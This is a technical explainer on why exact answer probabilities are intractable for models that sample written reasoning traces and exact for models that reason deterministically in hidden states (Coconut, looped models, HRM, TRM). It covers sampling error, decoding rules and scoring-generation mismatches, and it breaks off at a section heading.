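# Deterministic reasoning in hidden states: exact answer probabilities without readable reasoning

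## How a model that reasons before answering assigns a probability to an answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often around 100,000. At each step the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most of the strongest current models are reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working, called the *trace*, between the question and the answer.

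Reasoning traces improve a model's answers, but they make it much harder to compute how likely the model is to give a particular answer, which some safety methods need to know exactly. The *answer likelihood*, written $p(y \mid x)$, is the probability that the model, run as deployed on the prompt $x$, outputs the answer string $y$. One run of the network is enough to compute it for a model that answers immediately, but nobody can compute it exactly for a model that first samples a trace, except in toy cases. It can be computed exactly if the model instead reasons through a fixed computation on hidden vectors, with no words or random draws, but then the reasoning is no longer text that a person can read.

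### One run of the network for a direct answer

Take a model that answers without a trace, and an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Its probability is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. The last token has to be the end-of-sequence token, which stops generation. Without it the product would be the probability that the output *begins* with $y$, and "12" would also collect the probability of "12.5".

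One run of the network is enough because the person asking already knows $y$. They feed in the prompt and $y$ together, and the network computes a next-token distribution at every position at once. They look up the probability of each token of $y$ in the distribution at the position before it, then multiply these probabilities. In practice they add logarithms, since the products get very small.

This works only because nothing random happens inside the network. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) describes the model's internal state as a fixed function of the tokens so far. The paper contrasts this with a hidden Markov model, an older kind of sequence model whose internal state is random, so that every prediction requires a sum over the states the model might be in.

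*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that exact conditioning over complete sequences can be hard even when a model is efficient to evaluate token by token. The difficulty arises when a question about the model leaves part of the text unspecified, and asking only for the probability of an answer leaves the whole reasoning trace unspecified.

### The sum over traces

A reasoning model samples a trace $z$ and then an answer $y$. In many such models a special token marks the end of the trace, and Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, split each completion at that point. The probability of one trace together with one answer is still an ordinary product, $p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$. But the same answer can follow many different traces, and the answer likelihood has to count them all:

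$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Statisticians call this step *marginalization*, which means summing over everything random that happens before the answer. The view of the trace as a hidden random variable goes back at least to *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023), which used it to train models on questions with answers but no worked solutions.

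Suppose a model can write only two traces for some arithmetic question. It writes trace A with probability 0.7, and after trace A it answers "12" with probability 0.9. It writes trace B with probability 0.3, and after trace B it answers "12" with probability 0.2. Then

$$p(12 \mid x) = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.$$

Someone who runs the model once and looks up the probability of "12" after the trace will find either 0.9 or 0.2. Neither number is the answer likelihood, and that person can't tell from the result how far off it is.

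The sum is trivial to compute for two traces but infeasible for all the traces a real model could produce. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^{L}$ strings of length $L$, which is $10^{50}$ for ten tokens and $10^{5000}$ for a thousand. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the answer likelihood intractable because computing it requires a sum over all possible traces, and notes that a single trace may contain thousands of tokens.

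When traces are long, a short list of the most likely ones generally doesn't cover most of the probability. If the tokens of a 2,000-token trace have a geometric mean probability of 0.95, which makes the text very predictable, the whole trace has a probability of about $10^{-45}$, so any list that anyone could write down would cover almost none of the total.

The sum over traces also has no shortcut like the one for a hidden Markov model, which has few states, so different histories that lead to the same state can share one calculation. A language model's next-token probabilities depend on the entire text so far, so two traces that differ in one early word generally need separate calculations to the end. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) explains that the sum over traces is hard to evaluate even though the probability of any given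 question, trace and answer together is easy to evaluate.

One can also skip the trace, put the answer directly after the question and multiply the next-token probabilities as before. This takes one run and gives an exact probability, but for a model that answers without reasoning. On a hard problem, this probability can differ greatly from the one with reasoning, which is the reason for letting the model reason in the first place. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the two probabilities in their notation, and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate symbol for the same purpose.

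### Estimating the sum by sampling

If the sum is infeasible to compute, we can instead run the model $N$ times and count how often it outputs $y$. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces an exact average with an average over random draws. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) estimates a model's chance of answering a question correctly by drawing several answers, grading each as right or wrong, and averaging the grades. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions approaches the true probability.

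Its error is another matter. Each run is a hit with probability $p$ and a miss otherwise, so the hit rate over $N$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the error relative to the quantity of interest:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

If an answer has probability $p$, it is expected to appear $Np$ times in $N$ runs. The relative precision of the estimated probability depends on this count, and for a rare answer almost every run produces a different answer and adds nothing to it.

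| Answer likelihood | Traces for a relative error of 10% | Chance that 1,000 traces contain no hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 45 | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | about 100,000 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | about 100 million | 99.9% |

If an answer has a probability of one in a million, it takes a million traces on average to sample it once (Phan and colleagues also use the fact that the expected wait is $1/p$). Estimating the probability from a million traces gives a relative error of about 100%. Reducing this error to 10% takes 100 million traces, which at 5,000 tokens each is 500 billion tokens for one answer to one prompt.

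Research practice falls far short of this. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) tracks how uncertain a model's answer is at successive points in a trace. It samples 16 continuations per point and checks the result with 32. That is enough to compare trends, which is the paper's aim, but the smallest nonzero estimate 16 samples can give is one in sixteen.

Common answers are much easier to find by sampling. A popular technique, self-consistency, samples several traces and returns the most frequent answer. Phan and colleagues interpret it as a Monte Carlo search for the most likely answer under the full sum. A few samples can be enough when one answer is much more likely than the others, because the technique only has to identify that answer.

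Anyone who can look up token probabilities can get a less noisy estimate from the same traces by averaging $p(y \mid x, z)$ over them instead of counting how often the sampled answer is $y$. In the two-trace example, this roughly halves the variance per trace, from 0.214 to 0.103. The gain shrinks when the trace settles the answer, because $p(y \mid x, z)$ is then close to 0 or 1 and averaging it is nearly the same as counting. Phan and colleagues assume that traces settle the answer in question answering, on the grounds that good working should leave no doubt about it. This seems a fair assumption for most traces on problems with a definite solution.

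A more ambitious fix is importance sampling. It draws traces from a different distribution that favours the answer of interest, for instance by showing the model the answer as a hint, and corrects for this by weighting each trace by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the new one. Zhou and colleagues do this in training, but the ratio has very high variance because each probability is a product over thousands of tokens. They replace the ratio with its per-token geometric mean, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias. That trade-off can be worthwhile in training, but it is a poor choice for estimating the actual probability.

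Related work studies rare outputs when the model's *input* is random and its output is always the top token, and it faces the same sampling problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below $1/n$, the average of $n$ samples is nearly always zero, so it cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) work on probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, where they consider plain sampling infeasible. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies the estimates. It often beats the strongest earlier method when overestimates and underestimates count equally, but does worse when underestimates count for much more. They tested it only on single output tokens from small transformers of one,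 two and four layers, so it is not yet a method for reasoning traces of thousands of tokens.

Many uses call for the logarithm of the answer likelihood, where sampling introduces bias as well as noise. The logarithm is concave, so it falls more steeply below the true value than it rises above it, and underestimates pull the average down by more than overestimates push it up. In the two-trace example, the average logarithm from a single sampled trace is $0.7 \ln 0.9 + 0.3 \ln 0.2 = -0.557$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.573, while the true probability is 0.69. Averaging the likelihoods from two sampled traces before taking the logarithm raises this to 0.639. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of such an average as a training objective and gives the general result that its expected value is at or below the true logarithm for any number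 of traces and, under mild conditions, approaches it as the number grows. Plain hit counting is worse, since zero hits give a logarithm of minus infinity.

A variational lower bound on $\log p(y \mid x)$ can be computed using a second model trained to propose traces that lead to the answer. The gap between the bound and the true value depends on how well these proposals match the traces the original model writes when it reaches that answer. Because the gap is generally unknown, the bound can establish a minimum probability for the answer but cannot establish that the answer is rare.

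### Token strings, answers and decoding rules

"The probability of the answer" can have at least three meanings, and each one also requires a sum over reasoning traces.

The simplest answer probability is that of one exact token string. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways ("12" might be one token or two), so the probability of the text is a sum over all of them. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In practice, ignoring the alternative splits matters little, since the standard one has most of the probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that doing so changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex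 words. Reasoning traces have no comparable standard version, so the sum over traces can't be approximated by a single term in the same way.

A model can phrase the same answer in many ways, such as "12", "twelve" or "The answer is 12." The probability of an answer in the everyday sense is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that count as that answer, and Zhou and colleagues allow for this set to be infinite. For arithmetic, a small program that extracts the final number handles most cases. Programs and proofs are harder, and Arzhantsev and colleagues give the example of two pieces of code that implement the same algorithm with different names and control flow. This difficulty arises with or without a reasoning trace. Even if the probability of every string could be computed exactly, the user would still have to decide which strings to add together, so "exact" below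 always refers to the probability of a string.

Finally, the likelihood depends on the *decoding rule*, the procedure that uses next-token probabilities to choose a token. Temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the more likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses fairly typical settings: temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and at most 32,768 tokens per response.

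These settings can reduce an answer's probability to zero. Suppose the network gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 0.6, these become about 0.975 and 0.025. If top-p truncation at 0.95 comes next, it keeps only the first token, which passes the threshold alone. An answer that requires the second token at that point goes from a 10% chance to zero. The length limit matters too, because a run that hits it mid-trace gives no answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines its answer probabilities relative to one fixed decoding configuration and keeps a separate category for outputs without a usable answer.

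The decoding rule adds little difficulty to computing a likelihood if it is applied at every token, in both the trace and the answer. Hu and colleagues note that this differs from applying a temperature to whole sequences, which is intractable. In the extreme case, the software always picks the most likely token. The model then writes a single trace, so the sum over traces has one term, and one answer has probability 1 while all others have probability 0.

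### What different kinds of access allow

Sampling access lets a user send prompts and get outputs back. Likelihood access also lets the user get the probability of any output, including one the model has never produced. Access to the weights lets the user run any computation on the network itself.

Users of leading commercial models mostly cannot choose the decoding rule or see token probabilities when the model reasons. OpenAI's guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the settings for temperature, top-p and token log-probabilities from any request in which the model reasons. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, so its users can never use these settings. The restriction is older than GPT-6. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, requests with these settings raise an error unless reasoning is off. If a model allows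 reasoning to be turned off, the log-probabilities it then returns are for answers given without a reasoning trace, so they are the wrong quantity for anyone who deploys the model with reasoning on.

Anyone who holds the weights of an ordinary model can compute the probability of any answer in one run. If a model samples its reasoning before answering, the weights still give the exact probability of any trace and of any answer after that trace, and they allow better estimators than counting how often the answer appears. But they don't give likelihood access to the answer itself, because its probability is a sum over all possible traces. The developer faces the same sum as everyone else, so company policy doesn't fully explain the lack of access.

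## Models that reason in hidden states and why their answer probabilities are exact

The sum over traces is needed because a reasoning model samples its trace at random. A model can also do its intermediate work in *latent states*, which are activation vectors that are never decoded into words. If the same prompt always produces the same latent states, there are no alternatives to sum over, and the answer likelihood is a product of next-token probabilities, as it is for a model that answers directly.

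Much of the research on reasoning in hidden states builds on Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*.

### How Coconut works

A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. The network's layers process these vectors, with each position drawing on the positions before it, and produce a final vector at each position, called the *hidden state*. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last position's hidden state by a learned matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then samples a token and feeds its embedding back in as the next input.

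This cycle reduces a vector of hundreds of numbers to a single choice from the vocabulary at every step. Coconut leaves out the choice and feeds the hidden state itself back in. Hao and colleagues call a hidden state in this role a *continuous thought*. For one question, the process goes like this:

1. The software puts a marker token after the question, which starts latent mode.
2. The network processes the question and the marker. Its last hidden state is the first continuous thought, $h_1$.
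3. $h_1$ goes in as the next input, where a token's embedding would normally go. The network runs again and produces $h_2$, which goes in after $h_1$, and so on.
4. After $K$ thoughts, the software adds a second marker, which ends latent mode. The network then generates text in the usual way, with the question and all $K$ thoughts in its context.

The model has no defined next-token distribution in latent mode, because its hidden-state thoughts aren't meant to be converted into words. Researchers can still compute one to inspect a thought.

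A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as inputs, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues start from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and from examples that contain a question, a written solution and an answer. They first train on the full written solutions. At stage $k$, they then replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts, where $c$ is a number they choose in advance. For maths problems they use $c = 2$, so a problem with three written steps goes through these stages:

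| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | step 1, step 2, step 3 |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, step 2, step 3 |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, step 3 |
| 3 | 6 thoughts |

For maths solutions with more than three steps, a last stage keeps the six thoughts and removes all the remaining written steps.

The training loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced if it helps the model predict that text. Gradients can flow back through the thoughts because the model computes them without sampling tokens. Training is slower because each thought depends on the previous one, so a stage with $n$ thoughts takes $n + 1$ runs of the network in sequence. The stages seem to be necessary, since a model that Hao and colleagues trained directly on the last stage did no better than one that answered without reasoning.

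The model also needs a rule for when to leave latent mode. Hao and colleagues tried both a classifier that predicts from each thought whether to stop and a fixed number of thoughts. The two worked about equally well, so they used a fixed number in most experiments. After the last training stage, this number is six for both the maths problems and the logic puzzles.

Later systems keep this structure. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes Coconut and a successor, CODI, with the same equations. In both, the network computes a hidden state from the question and the earlier latent inputs, and a function $g$ turns this state into the next latent input. The function can leave the vector unchanged or apply a learned transformation. CODI's training compresses written solutions into latent states, without gradually replacing written steps as Coconut's does.

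### Why the sum has only one term

One run of the network is a function $f$ that returns the last hidden state. The first thought depends only on the question $x$, so $h_1 = f(x)$. The second depends on the question and the first thought, so $h_2 = f(x, h_1) = f(x, f(x))$. Each later thought depends on $x$ and the earlier thoughts, which are themselves functions of $x$, so the whole list of thoughts $z = (h_1, \dots, h_K)$ is a fixed function of the question, $z = F(x)$.

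For a model with continuous latent states, the answer likelihood is in general an integral over all the values these states could take:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)\, dz.$$

This looks even harder than the sum over traces. But if $z = F(x)$, all the probability is on a single value of $z$, which statisticians call a point mass. Every other value contributes nothing, and the integral reduces to

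$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F(x)) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, F(x), y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Suppose that after six thoughts about the arithmetic question from the previous section, the model gives the token "12" a probability of 0.72, and then gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.96. The likelihood of the answer "12" is $0.72 \times 0.96 = 0.691$. This likelihood is exact because the model's reasoning is deterministic, so there are no other lines of reasoning to sum over.

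The answer probabilities are exact because the hidden reasoning involves no randomness. If a model added random noise to each thought, it would still reason in hidden states, but computing an answer's probability would require an integral over thousands of continuous dimensions. Xu and Sato (2026) make the same distinction in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. They define Coconut and looped models as deterministic functions in which only the output tokens are sampled. Written reasoning also samples its intermediate tokens.

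Hao and colleagues used this kind of calculation to study their model on a logic puzzle with made-up category names. They stopped the latent reasoning early and multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each category's name to get the probability that the model would name that category next. After one thought, the most likely category was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", at 0.87. They didn't need sampling to get these probabilities. If the model had written out its reasoning, the probabilities would have applied only to that particular trace.

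The model must compute the $K$ thoughts one after another, because each is an input to the next, but it does this only once per prompt. The software can store the results, and each candidate answer then takes one scoring pass over its own tokens. Scoring 1,000 candidates takes one chain of thoughts and 1,000 short passes, which can run at the same time.

Computing an answer's exact probability takes a single pass, even for a one-in-a-million answer, whereas estimating it by sampling takes more samples the less likely the answer is.

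Producing the chain of hidden thoughts takes fairly little computation. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on 200 maths questions with GPT-2. Coconut took 6 runs of the network and about 0.10 seconds per question, including the answer, while written reasoning took about 26 runs and 0.35 seconds.

### Looped models with a fixed starting state

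A looped model, also called a *recurrent-depth model*, applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it emits each token. Each round refines the vectors at all positions without lengthening the sequence, whereas Coconut adds one vector to the sequence with every thought. In Xu and Sato's definition, the loop starts from the token embeddings, and each round's entire output becomes the next round's input.

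*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of looped language models. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger one has 2.6 billion in 48. Both normally run their whole stack of layers four times per token, which makes them as deep as ordinary models with 96 and 192 layers. They receive the embeddings of the text so far only in the first round. After the last round, an ordinary output layer turns the hidden states into next-token probabilities.

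Nothing in this process is random, so each token's probability is a fixed function of the text before it. If $p^{(4)}$ stands for the next-token distribution after four rounds, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p^{(4)}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

This is the same formula as for a direct answer from an ordinary model, but the network is deeper. The latent reasoning happens within each token's computation, so no separate latent phase has to run first. One run of four rounds over the question and candidate answer together gives all the probabilities.

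Two much smaller looped models solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, HRM, which has 27 million parameters. It has a low-level and a high-level module, each with its own latent state. The low-level module updates its state using both states and the embedded puzzle. After every second low-level update, the high-level module updates its state using both states but not the puzzle. According to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), HRM usually runs for up to 16 segments, each with four low-level and two high-level updates. Each segment starts from the states that the previous one reached. HRM therefore makes up to 64 low-level and 32 high-level updates per puzzle.

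Wang, Li and colleagues draw HRM's initial state vectors at random but keep them fixed throughout training, so the vectors act as constants in the model. Anyone with a copy of the model and the same initial vectors will get the same latent states for the same puzzle. A later section covers the different case of drawing a new initial state on every run.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaces HRM's two modules with a single network of two layers. It keeps a current answer $y$ and a latent state $z$, both in vector form, and alternates between two updates:

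$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \quad \text{(once)}.$$

One network can learn both updates because the puzzle $x$ is an input to the first but not the second. The model repeats this cycle three times per segment, for up to 16 segments, so it can apply its two layers 336 times to a single puzzle.

HRM and TRM output the whole answer at once. For a Sudoku, the last state gives a probability distribution over digits for each of the 81 cells, and the probability of a complete grid is the product of the probabilities of its 81 digits. One run is enough to score every possible grid, because no cell's distribution depends on what the model put in another cell. If each correct digit has a probability of 0.99, the correct grid has a probability of $0.99^{81} = 0.44$. If a puzzle had more than one solution, however, sampling each cell separately could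 mix digits from different solutions. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) adapts TRM's updates to run inside each step of a model that writes one token at a time, so each token again depends on earlier ones and the formula is the same as for Ouro.

| Model | Starting point | What repeats | When the question goes in | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Embeddings of the question | The whole network, with one new thought per run | Available to every thought through the context | Token by token |
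| Ouro | Embeddings of the text so far | All 24 or 48 layers, four times | At the start of the loop | Token by token |
| HRM | Fixed vectors | Two modules that update at different rates | At every low-level update | All cells at once |
| TRM | Fixed vectors | One network of two layers | At every update of $z$ | All cells at once |

Supplying the input again in every round affects the loop's stability. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that if the input enters only at the start, the process won't settle on a result that depends properly on the input. Resupplying the input doesn't affect whether the answer likelihood is exact, because a fixed computation is a fixed function of the prompt either way.

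### Written steps bring the sum back

The one-term formula applies only if the model goes straight from its latent states to the answer. Hao and colleagues ran an experiment in which it doesn't. They took one trained Coconut model and let it use between zero and six thoughts on their logic puzzles, after which it was supposed to write out any steps that were left. If $w$ is the written part after $k$ thoughts, the answer likelihood is

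$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)\, p(y \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k, w),$$

which is a sum over traces again. The traces are shorter than before, but even a few dozen sampled tokens allow far too many possibilities to add up.

Looped models also lose exact answer probabilities when they write out their reasoning before answering. Zhu and colleagues also trained "Thinking" versions of Ouro on written solutions, in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, and sampled from them at temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.7. Each token these models write has an exact probability, but computing the exact probability of a final answer is infeasible. Ouro's headline results on competition mathematics come from these versions, so they don't show what a looped model with exact answer probabilities can do.

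PLaT, a system by Wang, Peng and colleagues, is a less obvious case. Its planner computes a fixed sequence of latent states from the question, and its decoder turns each state into a segment of up to eight tokens of text. This text never goes back into the planner, so the latent states are as deterministic as Coconut's.

But the decoder writes intermediate steps before it gives the answer, which follows the words "The answer is:". These words can appear in different segments in different samples. The probability of one complete output is still a product, but the probability of an answer is a sum over everything the decoder might write before it. In PLaT's main version, each segment depends only on its own latent state, so there are probably shortcuts for computing this sum that don't work for ordinary traces, but it still takes more than a single scoring pass.

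### When the latent reasoning stops

A model's answer likelihood can still be exact when the number of reasoning steps varies. If that number is a fixed function of the latent states, it is also a fixed function of the prompt, so the likelihood formula doesn't change. This applies to Coconut's stopping classifier, provided that it stops reasoning whenever its score passes a threshold, and to the version of TRM in *Speed is Confidence* (2026), which stops as soon as a halting score rises above zero.

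Ouro has an exit gate that produces a probability of stopping after each round, and there are at least two ways to use it. The table below shows made-up values for one token. The second column is the chance of stopping at that round if the model has not stopped earlier, and the last column is the probability the network would assign to the next token of the answer if it stopped there.

| Round | Gate's exit probability | Chance of stopping at this round | Running total | Token probability |
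|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.370 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.378 | 0.748 | 0.80 |
| 4 | must stop | 0.252 | 1.000 | 0.90 |

Zhu and colleagues stop at the first round where the running total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops at round 3 every time, and the token's probability is 0.80. They point out that this rule avoids sampling. If the software instead used the gate's probabilities to choose a round at random, the token's probability would be the average of the last column, weighted by the chance of stopping at each round:

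$$0.100 \times 0.20 + 0.270 \times 0.50 + 0.378 \times 0.80 + 0.252 \times 0.90 = 0.684.$$

Both numbers are exact, but for different ways of running the same network. Ouro's training loss gives a third number because it averages the logarithms of the four token probabilities, which in this example corresponds to a probability of 0.632. Zhu and colleagues note that this average is not the logarithm of the averaged probability, so a likelihood read off the training loss will be wrong.

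Random stopping is manageable when there are few possible stopping points. Suppose a Coconut-style model draws its number of thoughts at random, up to a maximum of 20. Its answer likelihood is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{K=1}^{20} p(K \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_K).$$

All 20 terms use the same chain of thoughts, cut off at different points, so computing the full sum takes one chain and 20 scoring passes. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) describes a model that chooses when to stop by producing a marker token that ends latent mode. The marker's probability was close to 1 at every latent step, and only a required minimum number of steps kept the model from stopping immediately. Nearly all the probability is therefore on stopping at the minimum, and the terms for later stopping points add little to the sum.

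Random stopping is harder to sum over when each token has its own stopping point and later tokens depend on earlier tokens' states, because where an earlier token stops can change all the later probabilities. Even with only four possible rounds per token, a ten-token answer has $4^{10}$ combinations of stopping points, or about a million, and the prompt tokens may add many more.

During training, HRM's published stopping rule sometimes draws a minimum number of segments at random to encourage longer reasoning. This doesn't matter at test time because, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the original code ignores the stopping rule and always runs all 16 segments. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) changes the test procedure so that the model stops when its halting score passes a threshold, which is also deterministic.

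### Scoring has to match generation

To measure the probability that a deployed model gives an answer, the scoring run has to repeat the computation the model would use to generate that answer. With an ordinary model, this happens almost automatically, apart from small numerical differences between hardware runs. Looped models have shortcuts that reduce the compute needed for generation, and some of these shortcuts change the probabilities.

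Geiping and colleagues test several shortcuts on their recurrent-depth model, Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters and a block of four layers that it typically repeats 32 times, starting from a random state. One shortcut is early exit, in which the model stops repeating the block for a token once the next-token distribution barely changes from one round to the next. An easy token may need only a few rounds, far fewer than a harder one.

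Early exit affects how the model processes later tokens. To avoid recomputing the whole text for every new token, a language model keeps a cache of vectors for each earlier token and uses them to process later ones. A looped model caches a separate set of vectors for each round. If a token stopped after round 8, the cache has no vectors for it from round 9 onwards, which a later token needs if it loops for longer. Geiping and colleagues use the vectors from the earlier token's last completed round instead.

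If a scorer runs all 32 rounds on every token of an answer, the cache has no missing entries, and each token reads vectors that it would not have read during generation. The result is an exact likelihood for a slightly different model. To get the likelihood for the original model, the scorer has to apply the same exit rule and fill the cache in the same way as during generation. If a token always reads the latest vectors of the tokens before it, the scorer also has to process the answer in order, because each token must finish looping before the next one starts. This takes as many steps as generating the answer, which is manageable for a short answer.

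Other shortcuts raise the same issue. Huginn can share its cache between rounds, so with room for 16 sets of vectors, round 17 overwrites round 1. It can also start each token's loop from the previous token's final state, which again forces the scorer to process tokens in order. Early exit and cache sharing hardly changed the model's score on a test of conversation quality, which shows that the output stays about as good. It doesn't show that each answer keeps the same probability, since a rare answer's probability could change a lot without affecting an average score.

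Ouro normally caches four sets of vectors per token, one for each round. Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only one set while the model generates text. Accuracy on school maths was 78.92% with all four sets and 78.85% with only the last round's, but it fell to 18.73% with only the first round's. Versions that differ only in what they cache can therefore give very different probabilities, even though they have the same weights and are all deterministic.

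When Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, their fast generation software could run only a fixed number of rounds. They generated tokens at the full four rounds but calculated the training loss at the round where the exit gate would have stopped, so the tokens and the loss came from different distributions. This attempt brought no improvement, but a second attempt that used four rounds for both also failed to beat the earlier model, so the mismatch may not have been the main obstacle. The first attempt still shows how easily generation and scoring can end up using different numbers of rounds in practice.

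Software that serves many users at once can also change how many rounds a model runs. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a scheduler for Ouro and Huginn that acts on exit decisions with a delay, which adds an extra round. A scorer that followed the model's exit rule exactly would therefore stop one round too early. Exact likelihoods are still possible, but computing them requires both the weights and knowledge of how the provider runs the model.

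### Models that always give their top answer

Many of these models don't sample their answers. Hao and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, in all their main experiments. HRM and TRM choose the most likely value for each cell. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists this as a limitation, since both models can give only a single deterministic answer to a question even when several would be correct.

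The answer likelihood of such a model is exact but carries little information. The top token has a probability of 1 at every step, so the likelihood is 1 for the string that the model always outputs and 0 for every other. In the arithmetic example, the network gave "12" a likelihood of 0.691, but a greedy model answers "12" every time. The 0.691 is the probability of "12" if the model sampled at temperature 1 instead of decoding greedily. It is still easy to compute and may be a useful sign of how confident the network is.

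On the ARC-AGI puzzles, HRM and TRM solve about 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle, for instance with rotated grids or swapped colours, and return the most common answers. The result is still deterministic if the transformations are the same every time, but if the software draws new ones for each run, the result is random and one pass can no longer compute its likelihood.

To get likelihoods between 0 and 1, the developer has to sample the model's answer tokens. This works with Coconut. Wang, Peng and colleagues sampled 128 answers per maths question from a GPT-2 version at temperature 0.9. The first answer was correct for about 33% of the questions, and at least one of the 128 was correct for about 66%. The latent states were the same in every attempt at a question, so the answers differed only because their tokens were sampled.

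## Readable reasoning with the randomness removed

Coconut differs from an ordinary reasoning model in two ways: its intermediate steps aren't words, and it doesn't draw them at random. Only the lack of random draws removes the sum over traces. A model can write ordinary text without random draws too, so there are four combinations:

| | Same steps on every run | Steps vary between runs |
|---|---|---|
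| Readable | A trace made of top tokens, or sampled from a fixed seed | A freshly sampled trace, as in most reasoning models |
| Hidden | Coconut's continuous thoughts, Ouro's loop | Huginn's loop, which starts from a random state |

Both kinds of model in the middle column have exact answer likelihoods. If a model reasons in words instead of Coconut's vectors, and the prompt determines those words just as strictly, the likelihood still has only one term.

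### A trace made of top tokens

Suppose the software picks the most likely token at every step of the trace, then switches to sampling once the trace ends. The trace is now a fixed function of the prompt, $z^*(x)$, and the answer likelihood is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, z^*(x)).$$

In the earlier two-trace example, suppose the traces differ starting at the first token, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to trace A's first token and 0.3 to trace B's. Greedy decoding always produces trace A, so the exact likelihood of "12" is 0.9. If the same network samples its trace instead, the likelihood of "12" is 0.69. Both numbers are correct, but they describe different models, because the decoding rule is part of the deployed model. A developer who wants to rely on the 0.9 also has to use greedy decoding for the trace in deployment.

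The difference can be larger for less common answers. If "15" follows trace B half the time and almost never follows trace A, its probability is about 0.15 with free sampling and close to zero with a greedy trace.

As with Coconut's thoughts, the model has to produce the trace only once, and each candidate answer then takes one scoring pass.

### A trace from a published seed

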